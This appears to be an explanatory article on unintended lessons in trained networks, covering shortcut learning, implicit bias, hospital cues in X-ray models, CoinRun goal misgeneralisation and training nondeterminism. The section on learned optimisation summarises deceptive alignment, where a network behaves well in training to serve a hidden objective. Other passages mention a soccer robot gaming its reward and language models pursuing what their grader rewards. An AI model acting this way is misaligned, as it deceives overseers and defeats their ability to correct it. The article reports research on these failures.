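# Why neural networks and genetic algorithms make it hard to rule out unintended learned behaviour

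## What does it mean for a learned program to pick up an unintended lesson?

Neural networks and genetic algorithms produce working programs without anyone writing down the rules those programs follow. In ordinary software, a programmer writes what should happen in each situation. With these methods, the programmer supplies a way of scoring candidates and a search procedure that keeps whatever scores well. Networks found this way now recognise faces, steer cars and hold conversations, tasks for which hand-written rules never worked well. But the finished program may follow rules that its designers did not choose and do not know about. Since at least the 1990s, engineers and philosophers have asked whether anyone can be sure that a system has no harmful rules of this sort before it goes into use.

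### How training produces a program

A bank might use a hand-written rule that approves a loan for anyone who earns more than 30,000 a year and has never defaulted. Anyone can read that rule, argue with it, and work out how it will treat a future applicant. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, contrast such if/then code with machine learning code, which has no such list of conditions. A neural network that decides on loans computes its answer by doing arithmetic on a large collection of numbers, and no line in that computation refers to income or default.

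Those numbers are the network's weights. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. The developers then bring in training data (past applications, say, with a record of who repaid) and a loss, which is a formula for how far the network's outputs lie from the recorded answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small corrections:

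new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore moves them towards a lower loss. For example, suppose a toy network with a single weight *w* predicts 2*w* where the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. At *w* = 1 the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3. Real training does the same to millions or billions of weights at once, usually on small random batches of the data. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and nobody specifies what a weight should stand for.

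A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate solution and can work without slopes. Fleming and Purshouse describe the loop in *Genetic algorithms in control systems engineering*. It starts with a population of candidates, typically 20 to 100, each written as a string of digits. A fitness function scores every candidate, and the better ones are more likely to become parents. Crossover cuts two parents at a random point and swaps the pieces beyond the cut. Mutation then flips each digit with a probability of around one percent. The offspring replace most of the old population, and the loop begins again.

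### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

An unintended lesson is a rule or tendency that a system acquires in training because it scores well, but that its designers neither specified nor wanted. An early documented case comes from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive. He steered a Humvee through city streets while the network learned to match his steering to the view from a camera. After a few minutes of training the network could drive by itself, but when the Humvee came to a bridge it swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He later tested the network on many different images in the laboratory and found that it had been steering by the grass along the roadside. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts the episode and explains why he could not find this rule by inspecting the network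 directly. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many connections, so the rule was not stored in any single place.

The usual illustration is a story about an army that trains a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly, even on photographs held back from training, and then fails completely on a fresh set. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy weather from sunny weather. A 2007 statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg, in which the network sorts NATO tanks from Warsaw Pact ones, uses the phrase "unintended lesson".

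The tank story probably never happened. The writer Gwern collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they disagree about the decade, the country, the kind of tank and the flaw in the pictures, and that none can be traced to a first-hand report. The story most likely began in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested after a talk on tank recognition that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one seems to have shown that he was right. A newer example, the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow on the ground, did exist, but AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* points out that its makers trained it badly on purpose, to study how people judge such systems.

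Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels that influenced its answers showed that they depended on the bubbles and not on the insects.

The training code in both Pomerleau's and Dietterich's cases did what the programmers meant it to do, so neither problem was a coding bug. A coding bug is a line of code that does something other than what the programmer meant, and whoever finds the line can repair it. Here there was no faulty line to find. Pomerleau's program learned to steer by grass because grass was an excellent guide on the roads he had driven.

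A program can also learn an unintended lesson because its objective is wrong. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could. More data would not have helped, because the score itself favoured vibrating. Gwern considers errors of this kind more common than badly skewed data, and more dangerous, because a better learner pursues the wrong objective more effectively. Unintended lessons can also arise under a sensible objective, as when Pomerleau's network was trained to copy a competent driver and still learned to follow grass. The distinction is not sharp, though, since one could object that the network's real objective was to copy him *on these roads*, when Pomerleau wanted good driving on every road.

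### Where chance comes in

Both kinds of search use random numbers. Gradient descent usually starts from random weights and takes its examples in random order, and a genetic algorithm relies on chance for selection, crossover and mutation. A seed, the number that starts a random number generator, determines these random choices, so one might expect the same seed and data to produce the same program.

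Repeated training runs often do not produce the same network, and Cooper and colleagues separate two ideas that help explain why. A process is nondeterministic if it can give different outputs for the same inputs. A nondeterministic process is also stochastic if people can reason about its outcomes with probability theory, as they can with dice. A training algorithm on paper is stochastic, but running it on an actual computer adds less orderly nondeterminism. For example, PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, picks the fastest way to carry out some operations while the program is running. Because computers round numbers, adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and small differences can grow over many steps. PyTorch has a mode that suppresses much of this, but it slows training down. Anyone estimating the odds that a training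 run will go wrong has to account for this nondeterminism as well as the algorithm's random draws. How much the resulting networks differ in behaviour has to be measured.

Cooper and colleagues stress that although the training procedure is nondeterministic, any one model it produces is deterministic and always gives the same output for the same input. (A chatbot's replies vary mainly because its operator has it draw each word at random from the probabilities that the network computes.) Given the same picture of the bridge, Pomerleau's network would have swerved again. Chance affected what the network learned during training, but that lesson was fixed before the Humvee left for the bridge.

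### Three strengths of assurance

The simplest way to check a finished network for a flaw of this sort is to run it on a number of cases and look at the results. This gives evidence about those cases and some reason for confidence about similar ones. How much confidence depends on which cases the network processes in similar ways, and that is what is in doubt.

Statistics can provide a stronger result, a bound on the probability of failure, if the test cases are a random sample of the situations that the system will meet. For example, 3,000 independent cases without a failure support the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in a thousand cases. The bound covers only the average case, and it no longer applies when the situations change, as they did when the road no longer had grass beside it.

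The strongest way to rule out an unintended behaviour is a proof that covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would think to try. Engineers call this formal verification, and it needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A specification is fairly easy to write for a loan rule, but it is much harder to define staying on the road in terms of camera pixels. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a 2009 study by Nusser on this problem. According to the study, safety engineers distrusted neural networks even at very high measured accuracy, because nobody could feasibly prove good performance on all possible combinations of inputs. A developer who says a network passed its tests and a critic who says nobody can rule out a failure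 may both be right, because passing tests on some inputs doesn't prove that the network will work on all of them.

### Where the claim comes from

Muehlhauser's survey also collects three older statements against neural networks and genetic algorithms. Their arguments are rather different, although they seem to be the same when read side by side.

Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI, wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older, rule-based AI were nothing compared with those of the newer methods. Software built on a neural net or a genetic algorithm seemed to him "inscrutable", almost by definition. He argued that we can know that it works and test it on a number of cases, but that we will typically never know exactly how it works. His complaint is about this opacity, and he does not mention chance.

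In *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the difficulty of understanding evolved programs to how the task is set, since the designer asks for high fitness but doesn't specify how to reach it. Evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant parts, and finding the working core by hand is laborious and, she writes, "sometimes almost impossible". But it can be done, and her remark follows an experiment in which she and her colleagues did find out what had evolved.

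The experiment used a row of 149 cells, each holding a one or a zero. All the cells update together in repeated steps, and a shared table determines each cell's next value from the values of its near neighbours. The genetic algorithm had to find a table that would turn the whole row to ones if it started with more ones than zeros, and to zeros otherwise. There are 2<sup>149</sup> possible starting rows, about 7 × 10<sup>44</sup>, so the experiment scored each table on a sample of 100. Most of the 300 runs produced a shortcut. One typical table spread any block of at least seven or so adjacent ones, and turned the row to zeros if there was no such block. Long blocks are more likely where ones are common, so the table got about 90% of its sample right.

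But it had not learned to count. It was 65% accurate on 10,000 rows drawn without the sample's bias towards easy cases, so that most rows were close to an even split. On rows of 999 cells its accuracy was 50.3%, barely above chance, because evolution had tuned the block size to a row of 149. Other runs produced a table that spread blocks of zeros instead, and the two versions turned up about equally often. A few runs found much better rules that pass information along the row. Mitchell reports that it is almost always impossible to work out from the table alone how a rule like these works. She and her colleagues worked it out by watching the patterns that the cells made over time.

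Fleming and Purshouse were worried about a different problem, that a particular run might return a poor controller when the plant needs a good one. In the 2002 passage that MIRI quotes, they say that safety-critical applications seem unpromising for evolutionary algorithms because the algorithms are stochastic, and that nothing guarantees results good enough for use on-line, meaning while the equipment is running. Their brief for control engineers contains nearly the same passage and adds that researchers typically repeat a benchmark test twenty or thirty times because the search involves chance, and that the existing theory was unlikely to satisfy a standards agency. An engineer who runs the search in advance can discard a poor result and try again, but this doesn't help with a controller that scores well and has learned to follow the grass. Their passage therefore gives little support to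 the larger claim about hidden lessons.

Mitchell's row of cells shows three possible obstacles to ruling out unintended lessons. Chance decided whether a run favoured ones or zeros, the lookup table was unreadable, and the fitness test was loose enough that a shortcut scored well, as did better methods. Each obstacle has a different remedy. Controlling the random draws would help if the main problem were chance, and readable models or better instruments would help if it were opacity. If the problem were a test that too many different rules can satisfy, the remedy would be a tighter test, if anybody can write one. Which of the three is the main obstacle?

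## Why does gradient descent settle on rules nobody chose?

Mitchell's experiment involved chance, opacity and a loose fitness test, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The much smaller model below separates these factors. It can learn the wrong rule even though anyone can read its two weights and its training involves no random step.

### A model with two weights

The model receives two numbers for each object, a shape *s* and a colour *c*, and computes

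output = *a* × *s* + *b* × *c*

where *a* and *b* are its weights. The designer wants it to go by shape alone, so that the output has the same sign as *s*. In the training data, however, colour always equals three times shape. The data consist of two examples in the form (shape, colour): (1, 3) with the label +1, and (−1, −3) with the label −1.

The model outputs *a* + 3*b* on (1, 3) and −(*a* + 3*b*) on (−1, −3), so both answers are right, and the loss is zero, whenever *a* + 3*b* = 1. The intended rule, with weights (1, 0), satisfies this equation. So do the weights (0, 1/3), which ignore shape, and infinitely many mixtures of the two.

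Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular pair of weights. Let *e* be the error on the first example, *a* + 3*b* − 1. The squared error averaged over both examples is *e*², and its gradient is 2*e* × (1, 3). The slope for the colour weight is always three times the slope for the shape weight, so every step moves the weights forwards or backwards along the direction (1, 3).

Suppose the weights start at (0, 0). The error is −1 and the gradient is (−2, −6), so a step size of 0.01 moves the weights to (0.02, 0.06), where the output on (1, 3) is 0.2. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights approach (0.1, 0.3). There the output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, a perfect fit. But on an object with shape 1 and colour −3, a combination that never came up in training, the model gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

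Now suppose training starts from (2, 0). The output on (1, 3) is 2, which is too high, so the steps go backwards along the same direction and end at (1.9, −0.3). This also fits perfectly, since 1.9 − 0.9 = 1. On (1, −3) it gives 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, which has the right sign. No step was random in either run, yet the starting point decided the lesson. (Even the second model has not learned the intended rule. On an object with shape 1 and colour 10 it gives −1.1.)

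A thousand more examples with colour equal to three times shape would change nothing. A held-out test from the same source would not reveal the problem either, because both models would classify every example correctly. One extra example, (1, −3) with the label +1, would solve the problem, because only the weights (1, 0) fit both it and the other examples.

The result also depends on the units. At (0.1, 0.3), colour supplies nine-tenths of the output only because the colour numbers are larger and so produce larger slopes. If the designer had recorded colour on a scale nine times smaller, making it a third of shape, training from (0, 0) would have ended at (0.9, 0.3). The data would contain the same information, but the model would output 0.8 on the mismatched object (1, −1/3), which has the right sign.

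### What is proved about implicit bias

A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions and not others when many fit the data perfectly. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that for linear models like the one above, trained with squared error, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights if it reaches zero loss. This is because every gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions those inputs supply. In the example, (0.1, 0.3) is the point on the line *a* + 3*b* = 1 nearest to (0, 0), and (1.9, −0.3) is the point nearest to (2, 0).

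In this setting, neither the step size nor the random choice of examples at each step affects which solution gradient descent reaches, but the random starting weights can determine it.

Classifiers commonly use a different formula, the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the output grows in the correct direction but never reaches zero. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction settles. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, from any starting point, a linear model approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. In the shape-and-colour example, the weights settle in the direction (1, 3), which is the colour-heavy rule. A model that began at (2, 0) would classify (1, −3) correctly at first, but get it wrong once its shape weight passed 2.25. The result is specific to gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant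 that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

Researchers have proved much less about models with nonlinear units. The usual one, called a ReLU, passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that even for a single ReLU there is in general no simple formula for where gradient descent ends. Vardi and Shamir could prove only that it ends at most twice as far from the start as the nearest perfect fit. Lai and colleagues' theorems cover models with one or two ReLUs and data with far more features than examples. In these cases, gradient descent ends close to the perfect fit with the smallest weights, but not exactly on it. With *n* examples and *d* equally variable features, the gap is on the order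 of √(*n*/*d*). For large networks, the evidence is mostly experimental.

### Shortcuts in deep networks

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such experiments together as examples of shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to go by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. The training pictures could be classified by at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People assume that shape is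 the intended rule, but nothing in the training data singles it out.

Similarly, larger networks trained on photographs often fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and they classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Animals also rely on unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls, which surprised researchers because rats have poor colour vision. It turned out that the rats were smelling the paint.

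In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove why a two-layer ReLU network would learn a shortcut first. Each input is a row of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The true label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, so neither number helps predict it alone. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a small fraction of examples.

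Early in training, the weights for both features grow at a similar proportional rate, but the shortcut gets a much larger initial push, by a factor of roughly √*d*. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly by the shortcut alone. Their loss and gradients are then close to zero, which leaves very little to drive the growth of the true rule. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar, after about as many steps as the network would need to learn the true rule on the same task without a shortcut, it gets nearly every example right where the shortcut agrees with the label and nearly every example wrong where it doesn't.

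The proof covers only an extreme case, in which exceptions become rarer as the rows get longer. But in simulations with a larger fixed share of exceptions and rows of 100 numbers, several of the network's ten units learned the true rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

A feature's strength matters as well as its simplicity. According to an analysis in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network initially learns the unwanted feature faster if that feature is common enough and stronger in the input than the intended one. Colour had the same advantage over shape in the two-weight model.

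More data can dislodge a shortcut, but it can also install a new one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For *N* examples, a rule has the cost

bits to describe the rule + *N* × bits per label still needed when using it

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per label to encode what the rule leaves uncertain, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per label. The colour rule gives the shorter total description up to 2,250 examples, and the shape rule does beyond that.

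To test the idea, they trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with ink whose colour partly gave away the answer. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit's shape when trained on more. In another version, each image also carried a small watermark that predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use the watermarks. Given enough images, networks switched from shape to the watermarks, which would be useless outside that dataset. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

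That fit is impressive but somewhat circular, because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from how quickly a network learns the feature when nothing else is informative. So the theory can predict which feature a network will rely on from how easily networks learn each one separately, but it doesn't explain why colour is easy for them.

It is also unclear how much of the preference for simple rules comes from gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports one view that the preference comes from the networks' design, because networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training. Design does matter in the case of the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position as a shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

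### The X-ray study

The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

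They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together reached 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did best when the test mixed the two, where knowing where an image was taken helps. Sorting the patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861.

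To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
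| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals. In Indiana, however, networks trained on any of the four unbalanced sets scored lower than the one trained on the balanced set. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue.

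Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was wrong on only 12 of 22,062 NIH images. This proves that the clue was in the images, and the table gives good reason to think that the pneumonia networks used it, but nobody observed them doing so directly. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe a pneumonia model that had learned to identify hospitals almost perfectly. Removing the clue would have been difficult. The hospital network used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of an image were also enough to identify an NIH scan.

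Training at a single hospital would not necessarily help either. Another network could identify without error whether an image came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

### The agent that ran right

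The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning, where a system (the agent) tries out actions and training makes the ones that earn a higher score, or reward, more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

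The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened with several random seeds, so it was not due to one unlucky training run. The reward was for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted, so it was not at fault, unlike the reward for the soccer robot that vibrated next to the ball.

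Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but pursues an unintended goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck.

A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random picked it up in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way.

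To test whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Like many reinforcement learners, the agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The same reward had therefore produced two different wrong rules in one agent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found evidence that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

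Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues closely resembles the shape-and-colour example. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not determine which choice was correct, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

In CoinRun, the agent did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. These levels served the same purpose as the extra example (1, −3). This remedy doesn't always work so easily, though. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese appeared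 over quite a large area during training. A designer also has to suspect the right feature before varying it. The 100,000 original levels varied in other ways, but not in the position of the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) connects the problem to training for a high average reward. If the levels that would expose a wrong goal are rare, an agent that fails on them loses very little on average. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best reward achievable in a given level. In tests on small grid worlds, standard training produced the problem, and methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theorem requires. Language models may similarly learn to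 pursue whatever they believe their grader rewards, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the coin agent as a precedent for this.

### Could a network search for ways to reach its own goal?

An agent can run right without planning, using only fixed reactions such as jumping at obstacles and otherwise moving right. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider whether training might also produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, not on its effects. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, even though it keeps water in a bottle very well, because it doesn't search for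 ways to do so.

Programmers choose the reward but not the network's internal objective, which only has to lead to good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to seek red things could use all its planning ability to get to the wrong place. In the extreme case, which they call deceptive alignment, a network would behave well in training because doing so served some other objective.

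Why should training produce a search procedure? One of their arguments starts from variety. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a fixed amount *P* of selection effort. It can go into tuning the network's reactions directly, or into building a search procedure that adds *x* units of effort of its own in whatever situation the network meets. If the procedure costs *f*(*x*) to build, the total effort that benefits each situation is

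(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Tuning is divided among all *N* kinds of situation, while the search applies in full to the current one. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and *P* is large enough, the best value of *x* is *N*/2, which is 1 unit of search for two kinds of situation and 10 units for twenty.

Another argument relies on the preference for simple rules. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, so a training process that favours short programs might arrive at the general method even if training used only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also point to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who make plans and sometimes plan not to have children. They offer this as an analogy that would fail under close scrutiny.

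Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their case. The formula is a toy model, and real situations usually have something in common, which makes tuned reactions more useful than it assumes. Training also has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, and half of one may not help. Developers typically spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which favoured ready-made reactions. Search was clearly valuable in chess and Go, but programmers had built it in by hand, so those programs don't show that training would find it. There was also no precise definition of an optimiser to check a given network against. They thought that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that it was unknown whether later ones would.

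The coin experiments leave the question open, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation. An agent that plans a route to the end of the level and an agent with a habit of moving right would behave much the same in most levels. They would behave differently in a level where the only route to the end starts by going left.

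## How much does randomness in training change what a network learns?

The two-weight model learned a different rule when it started from different weights. Real networks start from random weights, and their training involves several other random choices. To see how much this matters, researchers train the same network many times, changing only the random choices. The resulting networks usually score almost the same on new data similar to the training data, but they can differ a great deal on unfamiliar data.

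### Where the randomness enters

Randomness enters training through the initial weights and the order of the examples. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Image networks often also train on randomly flipped or shifted copies of the pictures.

A seed fixes all of these choices on one machine with one version of the software. But PyTorch's official guide, *Reproducibility* (2026), warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain one reason in *OPEN-1B*. Different chips come with different random number generators, so an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics chip and an Apple graphics chip produce three different sequences from the same seed.

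Graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in training, also add numbers in varying orders. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post from an AI company, shows why this matters with a sum of three numbers:

(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

The computer keeps only about 16 significant digits, and 10<sup>20</sup> + 0.1 needs 22, so it rounds the first bracket to 10<sup>20</sup> and loses the 0.1. The numbers in a training run are usually closer in size, so a different order tends to change only the last digits.

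A GPU splits a long sum among many cores. If each core adds its share to a running total as soon as it is ready, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. According to PyTorch's guide, some of the fast code that computes gradients for language models works this way unless the user turns on deterministic mode.

The randomness in training is separate from the randomness in a chatbot's replies. An operator can set a model to always pick the most probable next word instead of drawing one at random. Thinking Machines did this with a large Qwen model, asked it 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

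The order of addition again caused this. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the chip splits its sums. When the company used code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. So a finished model is deterministic in the sense that Cooper and colleagues intend, but a service that runs it may not be. The weights never changed in this experiment, so the 80 texts are not evidence of a difference in what the model had learned.

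### How a tiny difference grows

Even an error in the last digit can affect what a network learns. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single bit in a network's starting weights. The two versions disagreed in their predictions about as much as networks that shared none of their random choices. The amount of variation between runs changed little across training lengths from 50 to 2,000 passes through the data.

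Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when this sensitivity occurs. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed one copy, and trained both with exactly the same batches and arithmetic. They then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If the blends have a higher loss than the two networks, the networks lie in separate valleys of the loss.

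Near the start of training, changing one weight was enough to send copies of a network into separate valleys of the loss landscape. The same change had much less effect later in training. Networks that had already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than networks that started with random weights, though the difference varied greatly between tasks. Further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

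Two networks in separate valleys of the loss landscape can still behave the same way. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. Researchers therefore have to compare the networks' behaviour to find out whether randomness in training changes what they learn.

### Why average accuracy barely changes

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) argues that the differences between training runs are mostly harmless. Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. He repeated the training 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, with a different random seed each time. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points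 apart.

Jordan's results suggest that training many networks and keeping the best gains little accuracy. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half they were only 0.02 points better than average, so almost all of their advantage had been luck. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 on the actual test set.

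This is because each network makes different mistakes, but about the same number of them. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. The number of mistakes on a test set therefore varies much like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

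For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives an approximate formula for this variation:

variance of measured accuracy ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test examples)

The calculation assumes that the networks are all about equally good and that they are well calibrated as a group, meaning that when 30% of them call an image a cat, it is a cat about 30% of the time. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation of test accuracy between networks is √(0.1 / 20,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, even though no network is better than another.

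For a developer who cares about average accuracy on familiar kinds of data, Jordan's result means that one training run is about as good as another, and a careful measurement of one is a fair guide to the next. But the networks may not have learned the same rule, since about a third of them recognised the first of those two images and the rest did not.

Such differences matter more when the input describes a person. Cooper and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose training code could produce many different credit-scoring models. Some would give two applicants clearly different scores, and others would not distinguish between them. An applicant's score then depends partly on which model the bank happened to get, even if all the models are equally accurate overall.

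Jordan also reports two exceptions, one of which is unstable training. When Jordan trained the large version of the language model BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version.

The other exception is distribution shift, a difference between the data used in training and the data the network is later used on. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. A random 50 of these networks would typically include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan found similar increases on two other shifted test sets and could not explain them.

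### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues had already offered an explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), which first appeared in 2020. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The data doesn't determine how these models behave elsewhere, so incidental details such as the seed can decide it. Developers nonetheless tend to treat the models as interchangeable. The training of the shape-and-colour model was underspecified.

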